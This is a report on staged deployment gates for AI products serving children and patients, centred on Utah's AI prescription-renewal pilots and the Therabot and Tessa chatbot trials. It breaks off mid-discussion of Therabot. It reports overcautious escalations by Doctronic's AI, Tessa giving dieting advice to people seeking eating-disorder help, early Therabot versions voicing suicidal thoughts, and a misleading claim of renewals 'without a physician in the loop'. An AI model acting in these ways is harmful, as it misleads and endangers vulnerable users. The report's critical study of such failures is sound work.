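# Staged deployment gates for small developers building AI for vulnerable users

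## What a deployment gate is and what it must contain

A deployment gate is a condition, set in advance, that an AI product must meet before people use it with less supervision or in larger numbers. Suppose a two-person company has built a chatbot that coaches patients through insomnia. A clinician on contract must read and approve every reply before it reaches a patient. After four months, she changes very little. Her hours are the company's largest expense, there is a waiting list, and the founders have to decide when she can stop checking replies.

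Developers have a deployment gate if, before the trial began, they wrote down which results would let the clinician stop checking and which would not. If they decide by how the last few weeks have felt, they have no gate. The criteria need to come first because by the fourth month everyone with a say in the decision also has a reason to want the answer to be yes. This problem is most serious where the users are children or patients, who are less able to catch the errors the clinician used to catch, and where the developer is too small to employ anyone whose job is to refuse.

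### The six parts

A usable gate has six parts:

1. The next stage it opens. "Launch" is too vague. In the insomnia example the next stage might be that replies go straight to patients and the clinician reads all of them by the following morning.
2. A measurable criterion. Two people who disagree about the product should still be able to agree on whether it passed. "The clinician is comfortable" fails that test. "The clinician marked no reply unsafe in the last 300 conversations" passes it.
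3. The evidence required: which conversations count, with which patients, over what period, on which version of the software, and who did the marking.
4. The person who decides, by name.
5. The written record, which holds the criterion as first written, the results, the decision with its date, and any risk that is still open.
6. The consequence of failure. The product stays where it is or, if it has already moved on, goes back to closer supervision. That return is a rollback, and the gate should state which events trigger it.

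People designing AI for hospitals propose nearly the same list. In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose that every move between deployment phases should require acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, rollback procedures and a record of unresolved risks. They treat autonomy as a permission that the hospital can revoke. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) also ties progress to predefined criteria, in this case for radiology software. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in general, and says they should advance on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. The agreement among these papers is some reason to take the list seriously, but they are design proposals and give no evidence that gates reduce harm.

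Rollback needs more planning than it appears to. If a company ends its clinician's contract on the day the gate opens, it cannot return to line-by-line review, even if it has committed to that in writing, because it has nobody left to do the reviewing.

### The stages of supervision

Gates sit between stages, and most products for vulnerable users could pass through some version of these five:

| Stage | What reaches the user | What the human does |
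|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Nothing | Staff try invented cases and score the replies |
| Prospective review | Only replies that a human has approved | Approves, edits or rejects each reply before it takes effect |
| Retrospective review | Every reply, immediately | Reads all of them afterwards |
| Sampling | Every reply, immediately | Reads a fixed share of them afterwards |
| Unsupervised use | Every reply, immediately | Reads none as a matter of routine |

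A supervised pilot is a limited trial anywhere in the three middle rows. Before prospective review, hospitals can add a step in which the software runs on real cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Xu and colleagues call this silent deployment, and would use it to record how often the software's proposals differ from what clinicians did. They add that good results at this step do not by themselves justify switching the product on. A chatbot is harder to test this way than software that reads scans, because what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

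The step from prospective to retrospective review matters most because patients then read bad replies before a clinician can catch them. Under prospective review, a bad reply only takes up a minute of the clinician's time. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI in gallbladder surgery, offers a principle that applies well here: the evidence should get stronger as the AI's output gets closer to an action that nobody can undo. A poorly chosen bedtime is easy to correct the next day, but a poor reply to a patient who has mentioned suicide may not be. So one product can need several gates, with sleep schedules moving to sampling while anything touching on self-harm stays behind a hard stop, a rule that forces the system to halt and hand the case to a person. Passing the case on to a clinician, parent, teacher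 or crisis service is called escalation.

Not every product has to reach the bottom row. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, described three stages for therapy chatbots as assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous. In their insomnia example, the model at the collaborative stage drafts a sleep schedule, which the therapist adapts before the patient sees it. At the autonomous stage, the model delivers the whole course of treatment. They thought the two earlier stages were more appropriate in the short and medium term, and left open whether full automation is the right goal. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) is stricter, and would give the AI only a constrained role in clearly defined uses, under continued supervision, even after it has proved reliable.

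### What a clean record proves

The obvious criterion for the founders is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which human reviewers accept the AI's decision. If a clinician accepts 98 replies in 100, the chatbot may be ready, or the clinician may be tired and no longer reading closely. Stade and colleagues warn that busy therapists may fail to check the drafts, especially if their employer has raised their caseloads because the AI is helping.

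*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these percentages should not be applied to a clinic. The drop is still worrying for any developer who plans to use agreement as a criterion, because clinicians may agree with the software when it is wrong. A developer can guard against this with little effort by adding known errors to the clinician's queue and counting how many she catches, with the software set to hold them back whatever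 she decides.

Serious harm is rare, so a short pilot will often show none, and the founders will be tempted to conclude that the product is safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who were making the same mistake about new operations. They recommended the rule of three: if *n* independent cases show no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's true rate is about 3/*n*, for *n* above 30.

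If the true rate of unsafe replies is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. With 300 clean conversations, the founders can rule out an unsafe-reply rate above about 1%, but not rates much below that.

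Even this bound holds only under conditions that a small pilot easily breaks. The cases have to be independent, and 300 conversations with the same 20 patients are not. The bound also covers the pilot's users as a group. Drug-safety staff apply the rule separately to subgroups by age and sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only 60 of the 300 conversations were with teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 5%. Finally, the bound covers only the kinds of unsafe replies the clinician notices, so if she misses half the unsafe replies, the 1% applies only to the other half. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on medical evidence, recommends checking how thorough the detection was behind any claim of "no serious events", how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

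### Launch dates, disclaimers and one-off tests

Developers most commonly substitute a launch date for a gate, which fails because the date arrives regardless of the evidence. European data protection paperwork records the launch date separately from the approval. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of a product's risks to people, which the developer must make before processing those people's data. The European Data Protection Board's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the board adopted in March for public consultation, has separate fields for the estimated launch date and the date on which a responsible official approved the assessment as complete. A developer who fills in both can see whether the launch comes before the approval.

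A disclaimer moves the job of checking replies from the developer to the user, and it is doubtful that users do it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, some with a disclaimer and some without. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Some 27% agreed that an inaccurate reply about chest pain was accurate, and 36% said the same of an inaccurate reply about headache with disturbed vision. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers, not clinicians, judged which replies were accurate, so the results are only suggestive. Still, a developer who wants to rely on a disclaimer would need evidence that it works, which this study does not provide.

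Even a good test goes out of date. In its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, describes the assessment as "a continual process, not a one-time exercise", which the developer should revisit when the technology, the purpose or the people affected change. Xu and colleagues would count any change to a model, prompt or knowledge base as a new version and have the hospital trace what depends on it before release.

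Clinical trials are also limited by whom they enrol. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports that symptoms fell in trials of specialised mental health chatbots among people with mild to moderate conditions, but that these trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk ones. An open product does not exclude these people unless its developer builds in a way to do so.

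### Why children and patients count as vulnerable

In European data protection law, the Article 29 Working Party defined vulnerability by an imbalance of power between a person and whoever holds their data, which may leave the person unable to easily consent, object or exercise their rights. Its examples include children, patients, mentally ill people and the elderly, as well as employees, who may be healthy adults. For a deployment gate, a vulnerable user is someone less able than an ordinary adult customer to spot the product's errors, consent to its use, or stop using it.

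*Trust issues*, an experiment on how adolescents judge online sources, provides some direct evidence on how well they spot errors. It asked them to find the mistakes on an inaccurate website. Depending on the condition, between 45% and 60% of the early and mid-adolescents found none of the factual errors, compared with 30% to 42% of the older adolescents. The younger group did better than the older one at finding typing errors. Chatbot prose usually has no typing errors, so it lacks the cue that younger users pick up best.

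Patients are in a similar position for a different reason. They ask because they do not know the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 98 lay people guessed whether a doctor or a language model had written an answer, and they were right about half the time. Participants rated the answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as real doctors' answers. The model was old, and current models make fewer such errors, but that progress does not help patients recognise the errors that remain.

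Consent is partly a legal matter. The Working Party observed that children may not be able to agree or object "knowingly and thoughtfully", so a parent or a school often agrees for them. A pupil also cannot easily decline or stop using an AI tutor that the teacher has assigned, nor can a patient easily avoid an intake bot she must use to get an appointment. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) describes children as having "far less power to avoid or challenge" AI systems than adults have.

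Reliance can also keep people using a system. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Those who had thought of suicide in the past year reported relying on it more and seeing more behaviour from it that facilitated harm. Participants with more severe conditions also had a weaker preference for escalation to crisis help. A developer who waits for complaints, or who lets users choose whether a human steps in, will therefore hear least from the people most at risk, so someone has to actively collect the evidence for a gate.

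### What makes a small developer different

A small developer here means a startup or an independent programmer with a handful of staff, a model rented from another company, little money and no internal reviewer, all of which affect the gate. The Working Party's list of possible contributors to an impact assessment includes a data protection officer, a security chief, the business units, and outside lawyers, security experts, sociologists and ethicists. A two-person company lacks most of these people. The Working Party nevertheless held that assessments can be scaled, and that even a small organisation can carry out one that suits its operations.

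Because the developer rents the model, the supplier can change or withdraw it, and the evidence from the pilot then describes a product that no longer exists. The gate should specify the model version and call for another check when it is updated. A shortage of money affects the decision itself, because the clinician's fees are hardest to afford when cash is running out, which is the worst time to choose a criterion. And with no internal reviewer, the person who decides is usually a founder who owns half the company. It would help to name an outside clinician whose pay does not depend on the decision, and to send her the criterion before the pilot starts so that a dated copy exists outside the company.

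Smallness has one real advantage. A company with 40 users can read every conversation, which a company with 40 million cannot.

### Who can impose a gate

The developer can set its own gate, but can also waive it. An ethics board, the committee that approves research on people, can refuse or halt a study, though its authority generally doesn't extend to the product sold afterwards. A customer such as a hospital or school district can write the gate into the contract and withhold payment or access until the product passes. The model supplier can set conditions in its terms of use and cut off a developer who breaks them, which stops any product that runs on the supplier's model. A regulator can attach penalties or grant permission in steps, as Utah has done with its staged prescription pilots. In the European Union, a developer who skips a required impact assessment, or fails to consult the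 data protection authority when required, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a two-person company is €10 million.

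## Utah's prescription pilots and their written gates

Since October 2025, Utah has allowed several health startups to give AI some of the work that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. The companies must pass through stages of supervision set out in signed agreements, which the state publishes, so anyone can compare the gates with what happened next. The best documented pilot is Doctronic's, in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Its original gate specified a number of cases but no passing score. Utah has since tightened that gate and required more of companies that joined later.

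### How the sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator relaxes a named rule for a limited, monitored test. Utah's legislature set one up for AI in 2024 and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign any agreement to relax a rule, and for health products that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. State law requires each agreement to specify the limits on what the product may do, the safeguards, what the company must disclose to consumers, and the reports that the Office will audit. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the Office may grant up to two 12-month extensions.

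The state agrees only not to enforce particular licensing rules against the company. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, including the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical software. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. For a startup that cannot lawfully offer its product without the agreement, termination is probably a stronger threat than a fine.

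The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps for getting an agreement. A company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then a long one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside clinical and technical reviewers read. It also gives the Office its privacy and insurance policies and a working demo to test. At the end, the long proposal becomes part of the contract, so the company writes the first draft of its own gate. The Office and the licensing agency have to approve the benchmarks, but a vague draft can still end up in the contract, as Doctronic's did.

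### What Doctronic agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but Doctronic, the Office and the licensing division signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026. Doctronic is a fairly large startup. It told the state that it had already handled more than 14 million chats and had physicians in all 50 states.

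A patient begins by proving her identity through an outside verification service and photographing her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, which holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. The patient can ask for a human physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a physician. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

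The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 drugs that it may renew, from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Human review then loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
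3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

Doctronic's plan moves from prospective review to retrospective review to sampling and stops there, so it never reaches fully unsupervised use. Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. It must also pass on complaints and any adverse outcome it learns of. Reporting the agreement rates separately is a good idea because a wrong acceptance can injure a patient, which is more serious than the delay a wrong denial usually causes.

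The gate's weakness is its criterion. Doctronic's proposal names three benchmarks for phase one but sets no number for any of them: the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the physicians' agreement rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The first is an odd choice for a safety gate, since the company can raise it by making the software less cautious. The only figure in the signed text that an outsider could check is the count of 250, and a count alone, much like a launch date, can be reached however well or badly the software performs.

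The agreement also lacks a rollback rule specifying which phase-two results would return the pilot to phase one. The Office can amend the safety protocol in writing. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and nullify the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But officials worried by a run of minor errors would have to negotiate a response while prescription renewals continued.

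Doctronic also had little evidence about renewals when it started. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone who has taken the same blood pressure pill for three years should stay on it, so most of the relevant evidence had to come from phase one.

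### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The Office later changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the Office's FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately after reaching 250 prescriptions, and the Office still has to approve the move.

The record of this change is unclear. The signed agreement counts patients, not prescriptions, but the law firm Hooper Lundy's account of the launch, *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, already described physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Dinsmore described the same rule. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in March by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, gives the figure as the first 250 patients, as in the contract.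 Perhaps someone involved was describing a per-class rule from the start and the contract was amended later to match, but this is a guess because the FAQ doesn't date the amendment. Either way, the contract and some public accounts of it gave different conditions for the same step, which a written gate is supposed to prevent.

The new rule is an improvement. The agreement sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, and the class for blood thinners and similar drugs has only five. If patients had renewed every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have come from that class, yet the old rule could then have ended prospective review for those drugs. If the Office's groups are the same nine classes, the new rule requires 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, 250 for each class. At five minutes a review, that would take a physician about 188 hours, compared with about 21 under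 the old rule.

Grouping drugs by class solves only part of the problem. Flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, was in the same class as the common blood pressure drugs amlodipine and lisinopril, so the class could have reached 250 renewals before anyone renewed flecainide.

Counting prescriptions also makes the gate easier to pass than counting patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions might come from, say, 120 people. If the AI has misunderstood a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake on each of her drugs, so the cases are not independent.

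### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. Overall, the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases.

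When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. This figure cannot be lower than the first physician's agreement rate, because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, no second physician checked it. For a safety gate, it would be more useful to have the second physician review a random sample of the approvals.

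Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the company has an interest in the results, so the independent review the Office has started matters more than usual. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to use. With 100 cases, a 91% agreement rate would be consistent with a true rate in the mid-80s, and 1,000 cases would narrow that range considerably.

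*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is sensible, because if two careful doctors agree on only 92% of renewals, it makes little sense to demand 98% from software. But the slides give neither rate. The Office now expects companies to publish both in their quarterly reports, so readers should be able to check such claims in future.

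After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic assessed the risk in cases where its AI and its clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside researchers who tested Doctronic's public chatbot adversarially found weaknesses, though Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that Utah's system has some safeguards independent of that chatbot.

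The software was overcautious in some cases, and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would raise the risk that the software approves something it should not, and the agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after such a change.

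### What 250 clean cases can exclude

If a medication group reaches 250 prescriptions and physicians find no AI recommendation that would have caused serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such recommendations is about 1.2% (3/250, by the rule of three). If the AI then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year in that group, the phase-one record would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 120 seriously harmful recommendations a year.

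A small company can't credit its AI alone if nobody was hurt in phase one, because physicians stopped any bad renewal they noticed. The gate should count errors in the AI's recommendations and rate each by how much harm it would have done without the physician. Doctronic's risk ratings of disagreements between the AI and physicians are a start, but they miss errors that both made.

The other difficulty is that phase one detects immediate errors better than slow ones. A renewal lasts up to 90 days, and the harm from staying on the wrong drug may take longer than that to appear. A physician who reviews the renewal the same day can catch a dangerous interaction, but she will not see that the patient's kidneys have declined if nobody has tested them.

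Phase two is supposed to supply the missing numbers. If physicians review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals and find nothing serious, the upper bound on the rate of serious problems in that phase falls to 0.3%. But Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a review of only 10% of cases, which conflicts with the signed agreement. Finding nothing serious in 100 cases would only exclude rates above 3%, a weaker result than phase one gave. Reviewing only 10% would also remove the one stage in which patients receive renewals directly while someone still checks them all. The Office should say publicly which version applies before phase two begins.

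### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews maintenance psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, sets pass marks, which its agreement with Doctronic does not. According to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before renewal, and the AI must agree with the physician on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after renewal, and agreement must exceed 99%. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

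Doctronic's five-month results would have failed the first of these tests, using either the 91% or the 97% figure. The comparison is a little unfair because Legion's range of drugs is narrower and its physicians may not count a request for more information as a disagreement. Even so, it shows why it matters to set the threshold and define how it is measured beforehand. Doctronic's agreement did neither, so people could cite 97% to argue for advancing it or 91% to argue against.

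Legion's AI also has hard stops. It must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If that means working hours, the wait could be three days, which is far too long for a patient who has just mentioned suicide. A developer copying Legion's gate should set a response time in clock hours and test whether it meets that time at night.

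Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals. Its AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams, so there may be no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. The Office calls this a care pathway pilot and applies stricter supervision. In the first stage, two independent Utah physicians must review and approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To apply for the second stage, the company needs sustained agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. The AI must stop if, for example, the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

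| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions | Renews maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams |
| Review before the prescription goes out | One physician; originally 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | One physician; 250 requests | Two physicians; hundreds of cases |
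| Result needed to advance | No number in the signed text | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Next stage | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | The next 1,000 requests, afterwards, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly review, afterwards |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| If something goes wrong | The Office can demand a plan, or change or end the pilot | Audits after incidents | Back to full human review after a severe adverse event |

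Nolla's rollback is the best feature in the table. The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the product returns to 100% human review as soon as it does. Nobody has to argue about whether the event was bad enough to justify the change. The rollback does require the company to keep physicians on call.

"No missed hard stops" is also a better criterion than agreement alone, because it covers the cases where a mistake matters most. But such cases may be rare. If only 10 patients in 300 had a condition that should have stopped the AI, and it caught all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, since an AI with that miss rate would catch all 10 about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The gate should therefore require a minimum number of hard-stop cases as well as a minimum total. A company that sees too few in real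 patients can mix in realistic invented ones.

Under the two-physician rule, reviewing 250 cases takes only about 42 hours of physicians' time, assuming five minutes per review. A developer with a narrow product and few patients can afford that. Double review also measures how often physicians disagree with each other, which the developer needs to know to judge whether the 95% threshold is demanding or easy.

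Strangely, acne creams have a stricter gate than blood thinners. Part of the reason is that Nolla's AI makes the first prescribing decision, whereas Doctronic's repeats one that a clinician has already made. The Office may also have learned from Doctronic, which came first. But people know least about the first product in a new scheme, so starting with the strictest terms would have been safer.

The scheme includes two other clinical pilots. August AI renews existing prescriptions under the same general model as Doctronic and Legion. Expect Fitness, another care pathway pilot, screens symptoms and delivers conservative physical therapy exercises.

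### The dispute of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check doses, side effects and new interactions, or a patient may stay on an outdated drug for months or years. The complaint about late notice is awkward for the state because the signed agreement commits Doctronic to sharing its benchmarking results with the state medical board.

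The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the Office and the licensing division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also promised to involve the board more and reminded its members that such letters should come out of public meetings.

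The state's main point was correct in April. While a physician approves each renewal, a patient faces roughly the same risks as in any telehealth renewal. But the purpose of the pilot is to remove that physician, so her presence is a reason to let phase one continue, not a reason to allow phase two. The agreement also sets no numerical safety benchmark, so it was unclear what missing one would mean.

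The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up the substance of the dispute in May. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record, not just the dispensing history, before renewing a prescription. The Office argued that many renewals already happen without the full record. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, and busy practices often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. A strict requirement would also shut out people with no regular doctor, who by one estimate are 22% of Utah adults. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline.

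The Office acknowledges in the memo that this comparison has a weakness. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember her, and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the AI has only a text conversation. The Office also concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. One of its reasons for the softer rule is again that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one, so the Office ought to reconsider that rule before any medication group moves to phase two.

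The Office conceded much to the critics on particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before each refill and escalate if the patient reported any. It also wanted a physician visit at about 90 days, with current lab results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These drug-specific gates are more precise than the main one. They also suggest that the original list was too broad, since the same memo describes it as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

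Mello also thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's legal responsibility if its errors injured patients, TechTarget reports. She warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Participants now also have to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Liability matters to staged deployment because a company that pays for its mistakes has its own reason to move slowly.

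Other critics doubted the sandbox itself. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called it a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He would prefer a common licensing standard for AI that does a clinician's work, like the one doctors have to meet. A common standard would stop each company from negotiating its own terms, and the gap between Doctronic's gate and Legion's is good evidence that negotiation produces uneven results. The case for the sandbox is that nobody yet knows what the common standard should contain, and supervised pilots are one way to find out. That case depends on the state publishing complete data, including the number of cases.

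Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension in a letter dated 13 May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. Unless reading 5% of renewals counts as oversight, an agreement that ended in permanent sampling would be hard to reconcile with the college's position.

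The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter, with two members present who had not originally signed it. At a special meeting in June, one member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this and skipped whether to do it, according to the board's minutes. The board and the Office have since formed a joint working group, which now sees new proposals before they are approved. The state had about 40 proposals waiting.

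The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it got much of what it wanted on the details. The Office removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and adopted the count per medication group. It also says outside evaluators will vet new proposals. Most of this could have gone into the first agreement if the board had seen a draft.

### Where the pilots stand

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one after about seven months. No state update published through early November 2026 reports that a clinical pilot has left its first phase. The Office expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that justified it, so any advance should be publicly visible. Utah's model is therefore still untested at its most important step, the move from prospective to retrospective review.

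While physicians were still approving every renewal, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertised authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement grants that authority only for later phases. A patient reading the page would wrongly think that no physician was checking her prescription, and a company that has already advertised the next phase will find it harder to accept a decision to stay in the current one.

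It is not clear whether the pilot is still running. Its 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended and the Office had to decide on before it expired. The Office's undated FAQ describes any continuation past October 2026 as the Office's decision and mentions no extension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* listed new pilots and outside evaluators on 5 October, but had listed no extension for Doctronic as of 4 November. If the Office did not grant one, the relief has ended and the ordinary licensing rules apply again.

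The state's criteria for extending a pilot also do little to check its safety. Under the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2025), the Office may consider whether the company's participation benefited the program, how much more the state could learn, and whether new AI laws are coming. It can consider safety only as "any other relevant factor". A pilot that was going badly might score well on how much more the state could learn.

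## Therabot and Tessa after their clinical trials

From the start of its first clinical trial, Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, sent its replies straight to patients, and staff read them afterwards. This is one stage beyond Utah's current pilots. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, also had a randomised trial, in which it sent only replies that researchers had written in advance. Its supplier later added software-generated replies, and people seeking help with eating disorders received dieting advice. A trial tests a specific version of the software, with specific users and supervision. Tessa's software changed after its trial, and Therabot's supervision would change if Dartmouth released it without staff monitoring.

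### What the Therabot trial tested

The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on Therabot in 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the first version expressed suicidal thoughts of its own and the second kept blaming users' problems on their parents. The team then wrote its own training conversations, modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for changing habits of thought and behaviour. More than two years before the trial results came out, evaluations of later versions found that over 90% of replies were consistent with best practice. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that this gave the team the confidence to start a trial. A pass mark set beforehand is a stronger safeguard than confidence after seeing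 a result, but the team did at least measure the replies before patients saw them.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot immediately and the other 104 to a waiting list, which gave them access after eight weeks. The app prompted the first group to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

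Participants qualified by questionnaire. The copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

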